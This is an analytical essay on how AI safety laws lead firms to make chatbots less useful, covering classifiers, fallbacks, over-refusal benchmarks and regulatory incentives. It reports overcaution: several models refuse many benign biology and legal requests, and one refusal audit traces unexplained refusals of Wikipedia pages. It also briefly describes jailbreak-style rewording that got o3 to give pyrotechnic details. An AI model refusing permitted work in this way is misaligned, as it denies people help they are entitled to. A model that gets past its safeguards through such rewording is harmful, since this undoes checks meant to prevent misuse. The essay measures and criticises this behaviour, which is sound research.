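# Compliance by degradation in AI safety regulation

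## What compliance by degradation is

On August 1, 2025, the governor of Illinois signed a law against using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and support work, according to the state regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). The makers of Ash, an app they market as AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois. The makers of Earkick, a mental health chatbot, kept it available there but in September changed their description of it from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Many such state laws do not cover ChatGPT because its maker does not market it for therapy, although an unknown number of people use it that way, as Shastri reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* (2025). A distressed person in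 Illinois could therefore lose access to Ash but still be able to use ChatGPT.

Compliance by degradation means meeting a rule by making a product less useful, with little or no gain in safety. Legislators write safety rules to prevent harms such as suicides or cyberattacks. Officials can seldom check for the harm itself, which may be rare or delayed and usually has several causes, so they check a *proxy*, such as a label, a refusal, a document or the wording of an advertisement. A firm can usually satisfy the proxy in more than one way and has a strong incentive to pick the *cheapest compliant response*, the action with the lowest total cost, including work, lost sales and expected penalties. That action sometimes makes the product safer, but sometimes only makes it worse.

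Whether Ash's exit belongs in the second group depends on what the Illinois law was for. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's regulator, told Shastri that the goal was to ensure only licensed therapists do therapy. By that standard, the law works when an AI therapy app leaves the state. If the aim was to keep people in crisis away from software that cannot handle a crisis, the exit achieved less, and how much less depends on whether Ash's users went to a therapist, to ChatGPT or to nobody. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* calls general chatbots a "regulatory blind spot" in the law for this reason.

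### Four forms of degradation

Firms degrade products in four main ways.

- They add notices. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots (programs that people talk to much as they would to a friend), obliges operators to remind minors periodically to take a break, according to the governor's summary reprinted by the California Legislature. A firm can do that with a line of text that users learn to skip, as they did with cookie banners.
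- They block or refuse. After a US government order in June 2026, the developer Anthropic added a filter to its Claude Fable 5 model that also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges.
- They weaken a feature or make it bland. From January 1, 2027 a chatbot in New York may not draw on what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). An operator could comply by switching off memory for everyone, adults included.
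- They withdraw, as Ash did from Illinois.

These acts count as compliance by degradation only where they reduce usefulness and hardly improve safety. Somebody has to establish this case by case, because a notice can give people information they needed and a block can stop an attack.

Three other responses to regulation look similar from outside. In *paper compliance*, the firm produces the required documents but changes neither the product nor how the product is made, so users are no better or worse off. Earkick's rewording is close to this, since Shastri describes a new label on the chatbot but no change in how it behaves.

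Compliance by degradation also differs from breaking the rule. An operator who knowingly left the prohibited features on for a fifteen-year-old in New York would risk a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Enforcement is the remedy for such violations, but it doesn't reduce degradation, which is lawful. Heavier penalties may even lead to more degradation, because they make it riskier to operate close to the legal limit.

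Expense and inconvenience alone are poor evidence of degradation, because real safety measures can involve both. A team based at Dartmouth College ran what Shastri describes as the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. A human monitored every conversation with the bot, Therabot, and stepped in when a reply was harmful or had no basis in evidence. Such monitoring is expensive and hard to offer to millions of people. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptoms than people who had not used the bot. The trial tested the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the monitoring contributed, but a monitor who can correct a harmful reply acts on the harm itself rather than on a proxy for it.

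### How developers make a chatbot safer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The *developer* builds the model and the *deployer* offers a product that uses it, though one firm may do both.

The oldest method is training the model to refuse. The developer shows it dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The model usually also starts declining harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, which is called *over-refusal*.

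A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can block a harmless request (a *false positive*) or let a harmful one through (a *false negative*). A developer worried about false negatives can set the classifier to block anything near the dangerous topic, but this produces more false positives. Some of these blocks baffle users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

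After a classifier blocks a request, the product can refuse or use a *fallback*, which sends the request to a less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal. That seems right for someone trying to understand a lab result, but less so for a professional who needed the stronger model. For companies that build on Fable 5 through its programming interface, fallback is off until they set it up, so the same classifier can lead to a weaker answer in one product and a refusal in another, depending on the deployer.

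Age checks and access limits screen users instead of requests. An age check can be as simple as a date-of-birth field. New York's law is stricter. Operators may take a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. They must also offer more than one method of checking age, at least one of which must either not require government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Access limits restrict a product to certain places or to vetted people. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to selected partners.

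Firms can put some of these tools in place much faster than others, and for a drafter this is one of the most important differences between them. It takes little engineering to add a notice, a regional block or a date-of-birth box, disable a feature, widen an existing classifier, or fall back to a model already on sale. The precise versions of these tools take research. A developer who wants a narrow classifier has to define which requests are dangerous, collect examples of both dangerous and harmless requests, train the system, and test it against *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get round safeguards. Refusal training needs similar care to avoid affecting harmless topics, and so does any age or identity check that a determined teenager cannot beat.

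Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, taken comments from experts, built new training data and retrained the system, and that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Government deadlines can have the same effect as a firm's own hurry. When the June order barred foreign nationals from the two models with immediate effect, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. When a rule takes effect before anyone can build a precise tool to comply with it, firms will use a blunt one, whatever the drafter intended.

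### Four forms of obligation

Lawmakers have mostly reached for four kinds of obligation.

- Duties to warn or label require a firm to tell people something. Since August 2, 2026 Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) sets out.
- Bans and liability forbid a product or practice, or make a firm pay for the harm it causes. Since December 2, 2026 providers may not place AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.
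- Tests or approvals make release depend on a result or on somebody's permission. Under the US export controls of June 12, 2026, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations only after the government approved it on June 26.
- Duties to document and report require plans, records and notifications. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models write and follow their own safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, as Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026), in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, explain.

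Actual statutes mix these. The EU ban is partly a test, since a provider's position depends on whether its safeguards are "adequate". Twelve US states have passed companion chatbot laws, which commonly include disclosures, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and bans on posing as a licensed professional (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). A California law of September 2026 combines documentation and testing by requiring chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

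The four are still worth distinguishing because the inspector checks a different proxy under each, so the easiest way to satisfy the rule also differs. Under a labelling duty the inspector looks for the label, and under a ban for the forbidden feature. An approval depends on a test result or an official's judgement, and compliance with a reporting duty depends on whether the file is complete.

### Who is responsible for the worse product

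Some argue that safety rules produce bland, evasive AI. The best-developed version of this argument comes from the regulation of online platforms. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller argues that vague duties to improve "design" or "mitigate risk" lead platforms to take down lawful speech. She cites the US SESTA/FOSTA legislation, under which platforms removed legal discussion of sex work. She also asked ChatGPT what a platform would have to keep from children under the proposed Kids Online Safety Act. It listed nine categories, including violent content that the US Constitution protects. A chatbot's reading of a bill is weak evidence of what the bill means, and Keller grants that the answers may be legally wrong. But she argues that a compliance department could easily read the bill the same way and act on that reading.

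California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar forecast about AI in October 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064. Newsday reported that the bill would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless the company could ensure that they would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it targeted only the most harmful features and left room for educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The veto left Newsom's forecast untested, but the bill's wording gives it some support. The bill required that a chatbot be "not foreseeably capable" of such conduct. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and a cautious lawyer who believed that might call a lapse foreseeable and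 advise a firm to leave the under-18 market.

The other camp, which also has decent evidence, holds that the firm chooses to degrade its model and uses the rule as an excuse. Anthropic describes its broad biology block as a trade-off it chose because misuse could be catastrophic and it wanted to release the model quickly, and it cites no law that required the block. According to a passage in its technical documentation, the company also limited Fable 5's usefulness for building advanced AI models. Jonathon Ready highlighted the passage, and Willison (2026) quotes it at greater length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's stated reason was that AI can now speed up its own development, but the restriction also hinders would-be competitors, whom its terms of service already barred from using Claude for that purpose. Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate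 in a case like this, and would be harder to separate if the company could blame a statute.

The Illinois case partly supports both sides. Ash's message to the users it turned away blamed "misguided legislation", but Earkick faced the same law and stayed, so the law did not force companies to withdraw. Earkick's decision does not prove the law harmless, though. Its chief executive called parts of the law "very muddy", and a firm that guesses wrong can be fined up to $10,000. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the Therabot research, made a more telling complaint, that Illinois had no clear pathway for a developer to show that an app is safe and effective. Ash's makers chose to leave, but the legislature had decided that better evidence of safety would not let them stay.

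## How to tell a worse product from a safer one

To show that a firm complied with a rule by degrading its product, a drafter or inspector has to answer four questions, preferably in this order:

1. How much harm did the change prevent?
2. How much *legitimate use* did it cost, meaning harmless uses that the product no longer serves?
3. Where did the people who lost those uses go?
4. Did the rule cause the change, or would the firm have made it anyway?

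The first two answers have to cover the same product over the same period, because a firm can make either one look good by neglecting the other. The third can overturn both, because people who wanted a harmful answer may get it from another chatbot, and people with a harmless question may get a worse answer there. Causation comes last because a product can be worse regardless of what caused it, and knowing the cause matters mainly for deciding whether amending the rule would help.

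### The trade-off curve

A safety classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Each possible threshold catches some share of harmful requests and blocks some share of harmless ones, and plotting one share against the other gives a curve. A stricter threshold moves the product along this curve, so it blocks more requests of both kinds. A better classifier shifts the curve itself, so the product catches more harmful requests while blocking the same share of harmless ones.

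Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 180 (90%) | 20 | 9,998 (1%) |
| Filter A, stricter setting | 196 (98%) | 4 | 59,988 (6%) |
| A better filter | 196 (98%) | 4 | 9,998 (1%) |

The stricter setting catches 16 more harmful requests and blocks 49,990 more harmless ones, or about 3,100 per extra catch. At its original setting, filter A blocked only about 56 harmless requests per catch. That average is therefore a poor guide to how many harmless requests the last increase in strictness will block, and the last increase is usually the one a new rule demands. The better filter makes the same 16 extra catches without blocking any more harmless requests. An inspector who saw only the catch rate could not tell the better filter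 from the stricter setting.

If each of the 3,100 wrongly blocked users loses five minutes, one extra catch takes up about 260 hours of other people's time. That is well worth it if the catch stops a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, but clearly not if it stops someone reading shoplifting tips that are all over the internet. The harm from a wrong block also varies. For example, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline ends the whole run.

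Catch rates also tend to overstate the harm prevented. Some of the 196 people were probably just curious, and others will reword the request until it gets through or find the answer elsewhere. Developers can rarely see what a blocked person does next, so most published evaluations count refusals without estimating the harm prevented.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests and counting how many it declines. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) consists of 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts from an automated pipeline. Its makers tested 32 models and found a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, take this as a sign that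 the trade-off is structural. But the same correlation would appear if developers had chosen different points along much the same trade-off curve, and it doesn't show whether a better method could shift that curve.

The older over-refusal benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public benchmarks and found that they refused few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal sets.

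RefusalBench is more useful for judging a safety measure because it tests whether models answer harmless requests as well as whether they refuse harmful ones. Weidener's team at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes. The benign request targets an ordinary human protein, the borderline request targets a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use request, which has both legitimate and dangerous applications, targets a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. The team also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests, which asked for practical help in making something more dangerous and gave no medical or defensive purpose. In May 2026 they ran every request five times on each of 19 models. The table shows the share of requests that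 each of seven models refused.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled. The older version already refused everything in the other two columns, so the newer one could not improve there. On these figures alone, the newer model is a worse product and no safer. However, Opus 4.7 may resist determined attackers better, which the benchmark cannot show because it contains no jailbreaks. An inspector would want jailbreak results before calling the change degradation.

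Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests and fewer than 4% of the benign ones. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests without refusing many benign ones, at least when the harmful requests are this blatant.

It is harder to say which of those two models did better. Weidener and colleagues score models by Youden's J, which here is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. Grok 4.20 scores highest at 0.787, Opus 4.7 gets 0.234 (down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6), and Gemini's rates work out to about 0.13. But the dual-use requests were framed as legitimate research, and anyone who thinks a scientist working on a treatment for a bacterial toxin should get an answer would rank Gemini near the top. The curve can't be drawn until someone decides which requests count as harmful, and if a statute doesn't settle that, the developer decides.

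A low refusal rate can also mislead. Pattison and colleagues asked 18 model configurations for help in getting round rules that were clearly unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and the models declined or deflected 75.4% of the time. Grok 4 was the most helpful, assisting in 58.0% of these cases, but it also assisted in 33.5% of the control cases, where the rule was sound. That gap of 24.5 points is not much wider than the average of 20.3 points for all the models. Grok 4 is more permissive than the average model, but only slightly better at telling good rules from bad ones.

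None of these percentages describes everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts close to the line between harmless and harmful. If 1% of a chatbot's harmless traffic resembles an over-refusal benchmark, and the model refuses 30% of that portion and no other harmless requests, its everyday over-refusal rate is 0.3%. The rate also depends on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models instructed to adopt various personas wrongly refused 14.68% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.37% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

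Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models, which a court or law firm could run on its own computers, on both benchmark prompts and real documents. Qwen 3 refused 2.1% of 1,000 English OR-Bench prompts but 0.2% of requests to extract key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs, and 69.0% when the user began by claiming to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. So although benchmarks generally exaggerate how much legitimate use an average user loses, they can understate the loss for people whose ordinary work involves violence, drugs or disease. A regulator who wants to measure this loss should sample real requests and report the affected professions separately.

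### Safe completions as an attempt to shift the curve

OpenAI tried to improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness by changing what it rewards a model for during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the company's earlier model o3. The model answered in full when asked in neutral technical language for the details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information in blunter words. OpenAI had trained it to judge requests by their apparent intent, which users can disguise.

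The new method trains the model to make its answers safe. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. It then produces its own answers, which automated graders score from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *h* × *s*, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful.

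The fairest test compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers also compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's, and judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

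This is decent evidence of a real shift, though it comes from the company that built the method, and the benefit to ordinary users looks modest. Helpfulness rose most, by more than one point on a four-point scale, on prompts that the automated grader classed as malicious, where a model earns credit for safety advice and lawful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues call the gains on benign and dual-use prompts small but significant. However, the grader tended to label ambiguous prompts malicious, so some of the larger gain may have gone to people with legitimate questions.

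*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from bare refusals towards safe, informative answers. Anyone auditing these models by counting refusals will miss cases where a model gives a vague summary instead of the answer the user needed.

### Where displaced users go

Chat logs give a partial picture of what people do after a refusal. Chatbots write with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared what users did next in each case, which isolates the effect of the refusal from that of the topic. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal clearly made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero.

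In several cases, a cruder comparison would have shown a much bigger gap. Koala-13b users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than users who got an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev compared similar cases. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. A firm that wanted to blame a safety rule for lost customers could quote the 21-point figure in good faith.

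In one group, using GPT-3.5-turbo, many people stayed after a refusal, and 78% of their non-empty messages then repeated or escalated the request. Someone counting refusals would have concluded that the safeguard stopped people it had only delayed. These logs come from older models on research-oriented sites, and Kireyev warns against applying the magnitudes to consumer products. The logs also end with the conversation, so they can't show whether a user who left went to a doctor, a rival chatbot or nobody.

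Italy's ChatGPT ban is better evidence about withdrawals. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return late that month. Google searches for "VPN", a tool that hides a user's location, rose during the ban and then returned to their earlier level, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT, and programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant the ban did not cover. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to count all Italian users as protected, or all of them as deprived.

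### Whether the rule caused the change

A 2025 audit of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models shows why the fourth question is the hardest. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which repeats the same test every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 related Wikipedia pages. The system sends each page to a model with the instruction "repeat after me" and records whether the model refuses. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation classifier every week.

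Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with the moderation classifier and DeepSeek's model in between. These levels deserve some caution because few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopaedia, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. GPT-5's low figure also excludes answers where the model summarised or cut a page without openly refusing. The design is much better suited to detecting changes over time, because the pages stay fixed.

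In the week of September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. The rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the refusals cited dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%. On September 3, Texas legislators had passed a bill that lets private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a policy change.

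To check whether chance could explain the jump, Dai and colleagues ran several pages another 100 times. GPT-4.1 never repeated the "Abortion" page in full, openly refusing 88 times and evading the request the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, which it had never refused in earlier rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals probably did increase, but could only speculate about why.

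The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A round of queries takes about ten days and is dated by when it finishes, so the change in GPT-5 could have come well before the vote. AI Watchman also follows 52 categories across several models, so some refusal rates will jump in any given month, usually close to some event in the news. Shortly before the abortion spike, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image had risen from 20% to 60%. Dai's team tentatively linked that rise to the war in Gaza and cited no new law. The Texas bill, as Dai's team describes it, was aimed at people who distribute pills, and a chatbot isn't distributing pills when it repeats Wikipedia.

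Stronger evidence would come from comparing places. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) did this for the Italian ban in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This removes anything that affected all four at once, such as a new version of a popular tool. In the first two business days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce work, while experienced ones did slightly less on routine tasks. Few people would have guessed the first result, which is a good reason to measure the effect of a withdrawal instead of assuming a loss. *Beyond Code* notes that a ban's measured effect is smaller when people evade it.

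For the Texas bill, the equivalent test would be to send the same prompts from Texas and from places with no such law. A difference would point to the law, but finding none would prove little, because a firm may apply its strictest policy everywhere, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models worldwide in response to an American order about foreign nationals. Comparing developers by the country of their headquarters is a poor substitute for this test. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in refusals of benign requests, though their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of these requests and the other five Asian models refused 6% or less, so company policy clearly mattered a lot.

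Several dates are more useful than one. A law has separate dates for its proposal, passage and entry into force, and sometimes for its suspension by a court. A firm may act on any of these, so an analyst should choose the relevant date before looking at the data. A reversal is especially informative. Italian VPN searches fell after ChatGPT returned, which makes it much harder to attribute the earlier rise to coincidence.

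Another check is to compare the product with rivals that the rule does not cover. If ChatGPT, which the Illinois therapy law does not cover, had cut back conversations about mental health in the same month that Ash left the state, the law would be a less convincing explanation for both changes. This comparison can fail, since an uncovered firm may expect the legislature to regulate it next. Comparing older and newer products from the same company can also help. Refusals on Israel rose in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 over the same period, which is evidence against a company-wide legal policy as the cause, though OpenAI may have changed one model before the other.

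An analyst should also ask whether commercial or reputational motives would have led the company to make the same change without the rule. A free service saves money when it withdraws an expensive feature, and a company that has just had bad publicity over medical advice has its own reasons to refuse questions about dosages. Internal records from before the law are the best evidence of such motives. If a firm had already planned to drop the feature, repealing the law is unlikely to bring it back.

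## How to predict the cheapest way to comply

A drafter can often foresee degradation before a rule takes effect by working out what each way of satisfying its text would cost a firm.

1. List every response that would satisfy the text, including those nobody in the legislature wants.
2. Estimate what each would cost the firm: the work, plus the sales it would lose, plus the expected penalty (the size of any penalty times the chance of having to pay it).
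3. Assume that the firm will take the cheapest.

Step one is easy to do badly because the drafter already has a hoped-for response in mind. A chatbot can help by suggesting others. Keller used the wording of a European Commission letter to X to ask ChatGPT what a platform must do about risks to civic discourse under the EU's Digital Services Act. The answer recommended "Proactive Monitoring" of posts, although EU law forbids governments to require general monitoring of users. It also listed duties that apply only to platforms with more than 45 million EU users, without mentioning the threshold. As with her question about the Kids Online Safety Act, a cautious firm might follow such advice even where it is legally wrong.

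The list should also include breaking the rule. A 10% chance of paying a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, and if every lawful response costs more than that, some firms will disobey.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer must stop its chatbot from giving instructions for a certain kind of attack. The table shows the first-year cost of three possible responses, in millions of dollars. All three satisfy the rule, so for now the expected penalty is zero.

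| Response | Work | Lost sales | Total | Total with a charge of twice the lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise classifier | 20 | 1 | 21 | 23 |
| Broad block | 2 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Without the charge, the firm blocks broadly. The drafter can predict this without exact figures, because the firm would prefer the precise classifier only if it cost less than 10 to build. With the charge, the precise classifier is cheapest. A smaller charge would also have worked. Before any charge, the broad block is 10 cheaper overall than the classifier, even though it loses 8 more in sales, so any charge above 1.25 times lost sales makes the classifier cheaper.

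A longer planning horizon can have the same effect as the charge, because building the classifier is mostly a one-off expense, whereas the block loses sales every year. Over three years, ignoring upkeep, the totals without any charge are again 23, 29 and 90, so a firm that expects the product and the rule to last has a reason to build the classifier. Anthropic blocked biology questions broadly when it launched Fable 5 and moved to a narrower classifier about two months later, which fits this pattern.

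Penalties can make the broad block the cheaper option. Suppose a serious miss brings a fine of $100 million, and the chance of one is 10% with the precise classifier and 2% with the broad block. The expected fine adds $10 million to the cost of the classifier and $2 million to the cost of the block. Even with the charge for lost sales, the block then costs $31 million and the classifier $33 million. A legislature that raised the fine to make firms take safety seriously could therefore lead them to block more harmless requests.

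The cheapest response also depends on the firm's size. A start-up with a tenth of the sales would lose a tenth as much from each response, but a classifier would still cost it 20 to build. Even with the charge, its totals are 20.3 for the classifier, 4.7 for the block and 9 for withdrawal, so it would still block broadly. A drafter should calculate the totals for a small firm as well as a large one, and check whether the small firm could buy a good classifier instead of building one.

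Lost sales are an imperfect measure of harm to users. A student on a free plan who can't get help with a toxicology assignment costs the firm no revenue, and paying customers may keep their subscriptions despite worse answers. Lost sales can also overstate harm, since a customer who moves to an equally good rival costs the firm a sale but loses very little.

Some firms do more for safety than the cheapest response requires, because their staff care about it or because they fear for their reputation. The assumption in step three is still sensible for drafting, because the rule also has to work on firms that don't care.

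### Why effort moves to what the rule measures

Economists have a general explanation for this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In the simplest version the worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and earns α₁ and α₂ per unit of each. The worker chooses the two efforts to maximise

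α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *C* is the personal cost of the total effort. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the worker spends it on the task that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract, since people do some work conscientiously without a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be.

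A regulator who penalises harmful answers but doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests is in a similar position to the employer, except that customers pay the developer for usefulness. α₂ is therefore above zero even if the regulator ignores usefulness, and degradation should be worst in uses that bring in little money. The theory also applies within safety. If a regulator tests only whether a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous prompts, the developer has less reason to work on jailbreaks that are not on the list.

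Weakening the incentive is harder in safety law than in a pay negotiation. A school can operate without bonuses, but few legislators would accept a light penalty for helping someone build a biological weapon just because over-refusal is hard to measure. For dangers like that, it is better to start measuring what the rule leaves out.

### Visible harms and invisible losses

Regulators themselves have lopsided incentives. The best-studied case is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and newspapers report their deaths. If it rejects or delays a good one, some patients die of their disease, but usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

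Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, express the imbalance as a weight, *w*, on the deaths a drug causes. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* but lowers it by *r* through side effects. Someone who only wants patients to live approves the drug whenever *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who counts a death caused by the drug as *w* times as bad as a death from the disease approves it only when *i* is greater than *w* × *r*. If *w* is 1.5, a drug that kills 10% of patients has to save more than 15%. If people blame an official only for the deaths a drug causes, the official behaves as if *w* were very large.

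Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked FDA officials in a training course why they were reluctant to act on their best estimates of uncertain risks. The most common answer was that they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Fear of liability had a similar effect on judges. In a survey, 91 state judges had to choose which of two equally effective drugs a company should sell. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% chose the old drug, mostly because they thought its known risk would bring less liability. If the company never sells the new drug, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

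An official whom the public blames only for attacks will probably favour a stricter AI filter almost regardless of how many harmless requests it blocks. A developer's lawyers have a similar incentive, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, while a refusal rarely does.

There is good evidence that the bias can shrink. On October 11, 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* treats such cases as rare, because patients are seldom so well organised. A less dramatic change probably affected more drugs. In 1992 Congress set target times for reviews, which gave it a way to measure delay, and let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for the reviews. The median approval time for a standard drug fell from 22 months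 in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Faster reviews may have led to more adverse reactions, since Viscusi and Zeckhauser also cite research linking longer reviews to fewer of them.

A regulator that is too cautious about some things can be too lax about others. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept for different diseases, given the harm each disease does. The usual limit is 2.5%. The paper puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective therapy. For prostate cancer, it estimates 1.2% to 1.5%, which means the usual standard was too lax. Similarly, a single refusal standard for every dangerous topic would probably block too much where misuse does little damage and too little where it could be catastrophic.

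### Liability for what other people say

Lawyers call it *collateral censorship* when a party that is legally liable for another's speech removes too much of it. Sadeghi (2019), in *Election Speech and Collateral Censorship*, cites a billboard company that refused to display a nonprofit's campaign advertisement after a threat of legal action. Under the common law, the company that carries a message can be as liable for it as the speaker.

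The nonprofit and the billboard company have very different amounts to gain, however. Suppose the advertisement is worth $50,000 to the nonprofit, the billboard company earns $5,000 in rent, and either would face a 1% chance of paying $1 million under the same law. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the nonprofit would run the advertisement and the billboard company would refuse it.

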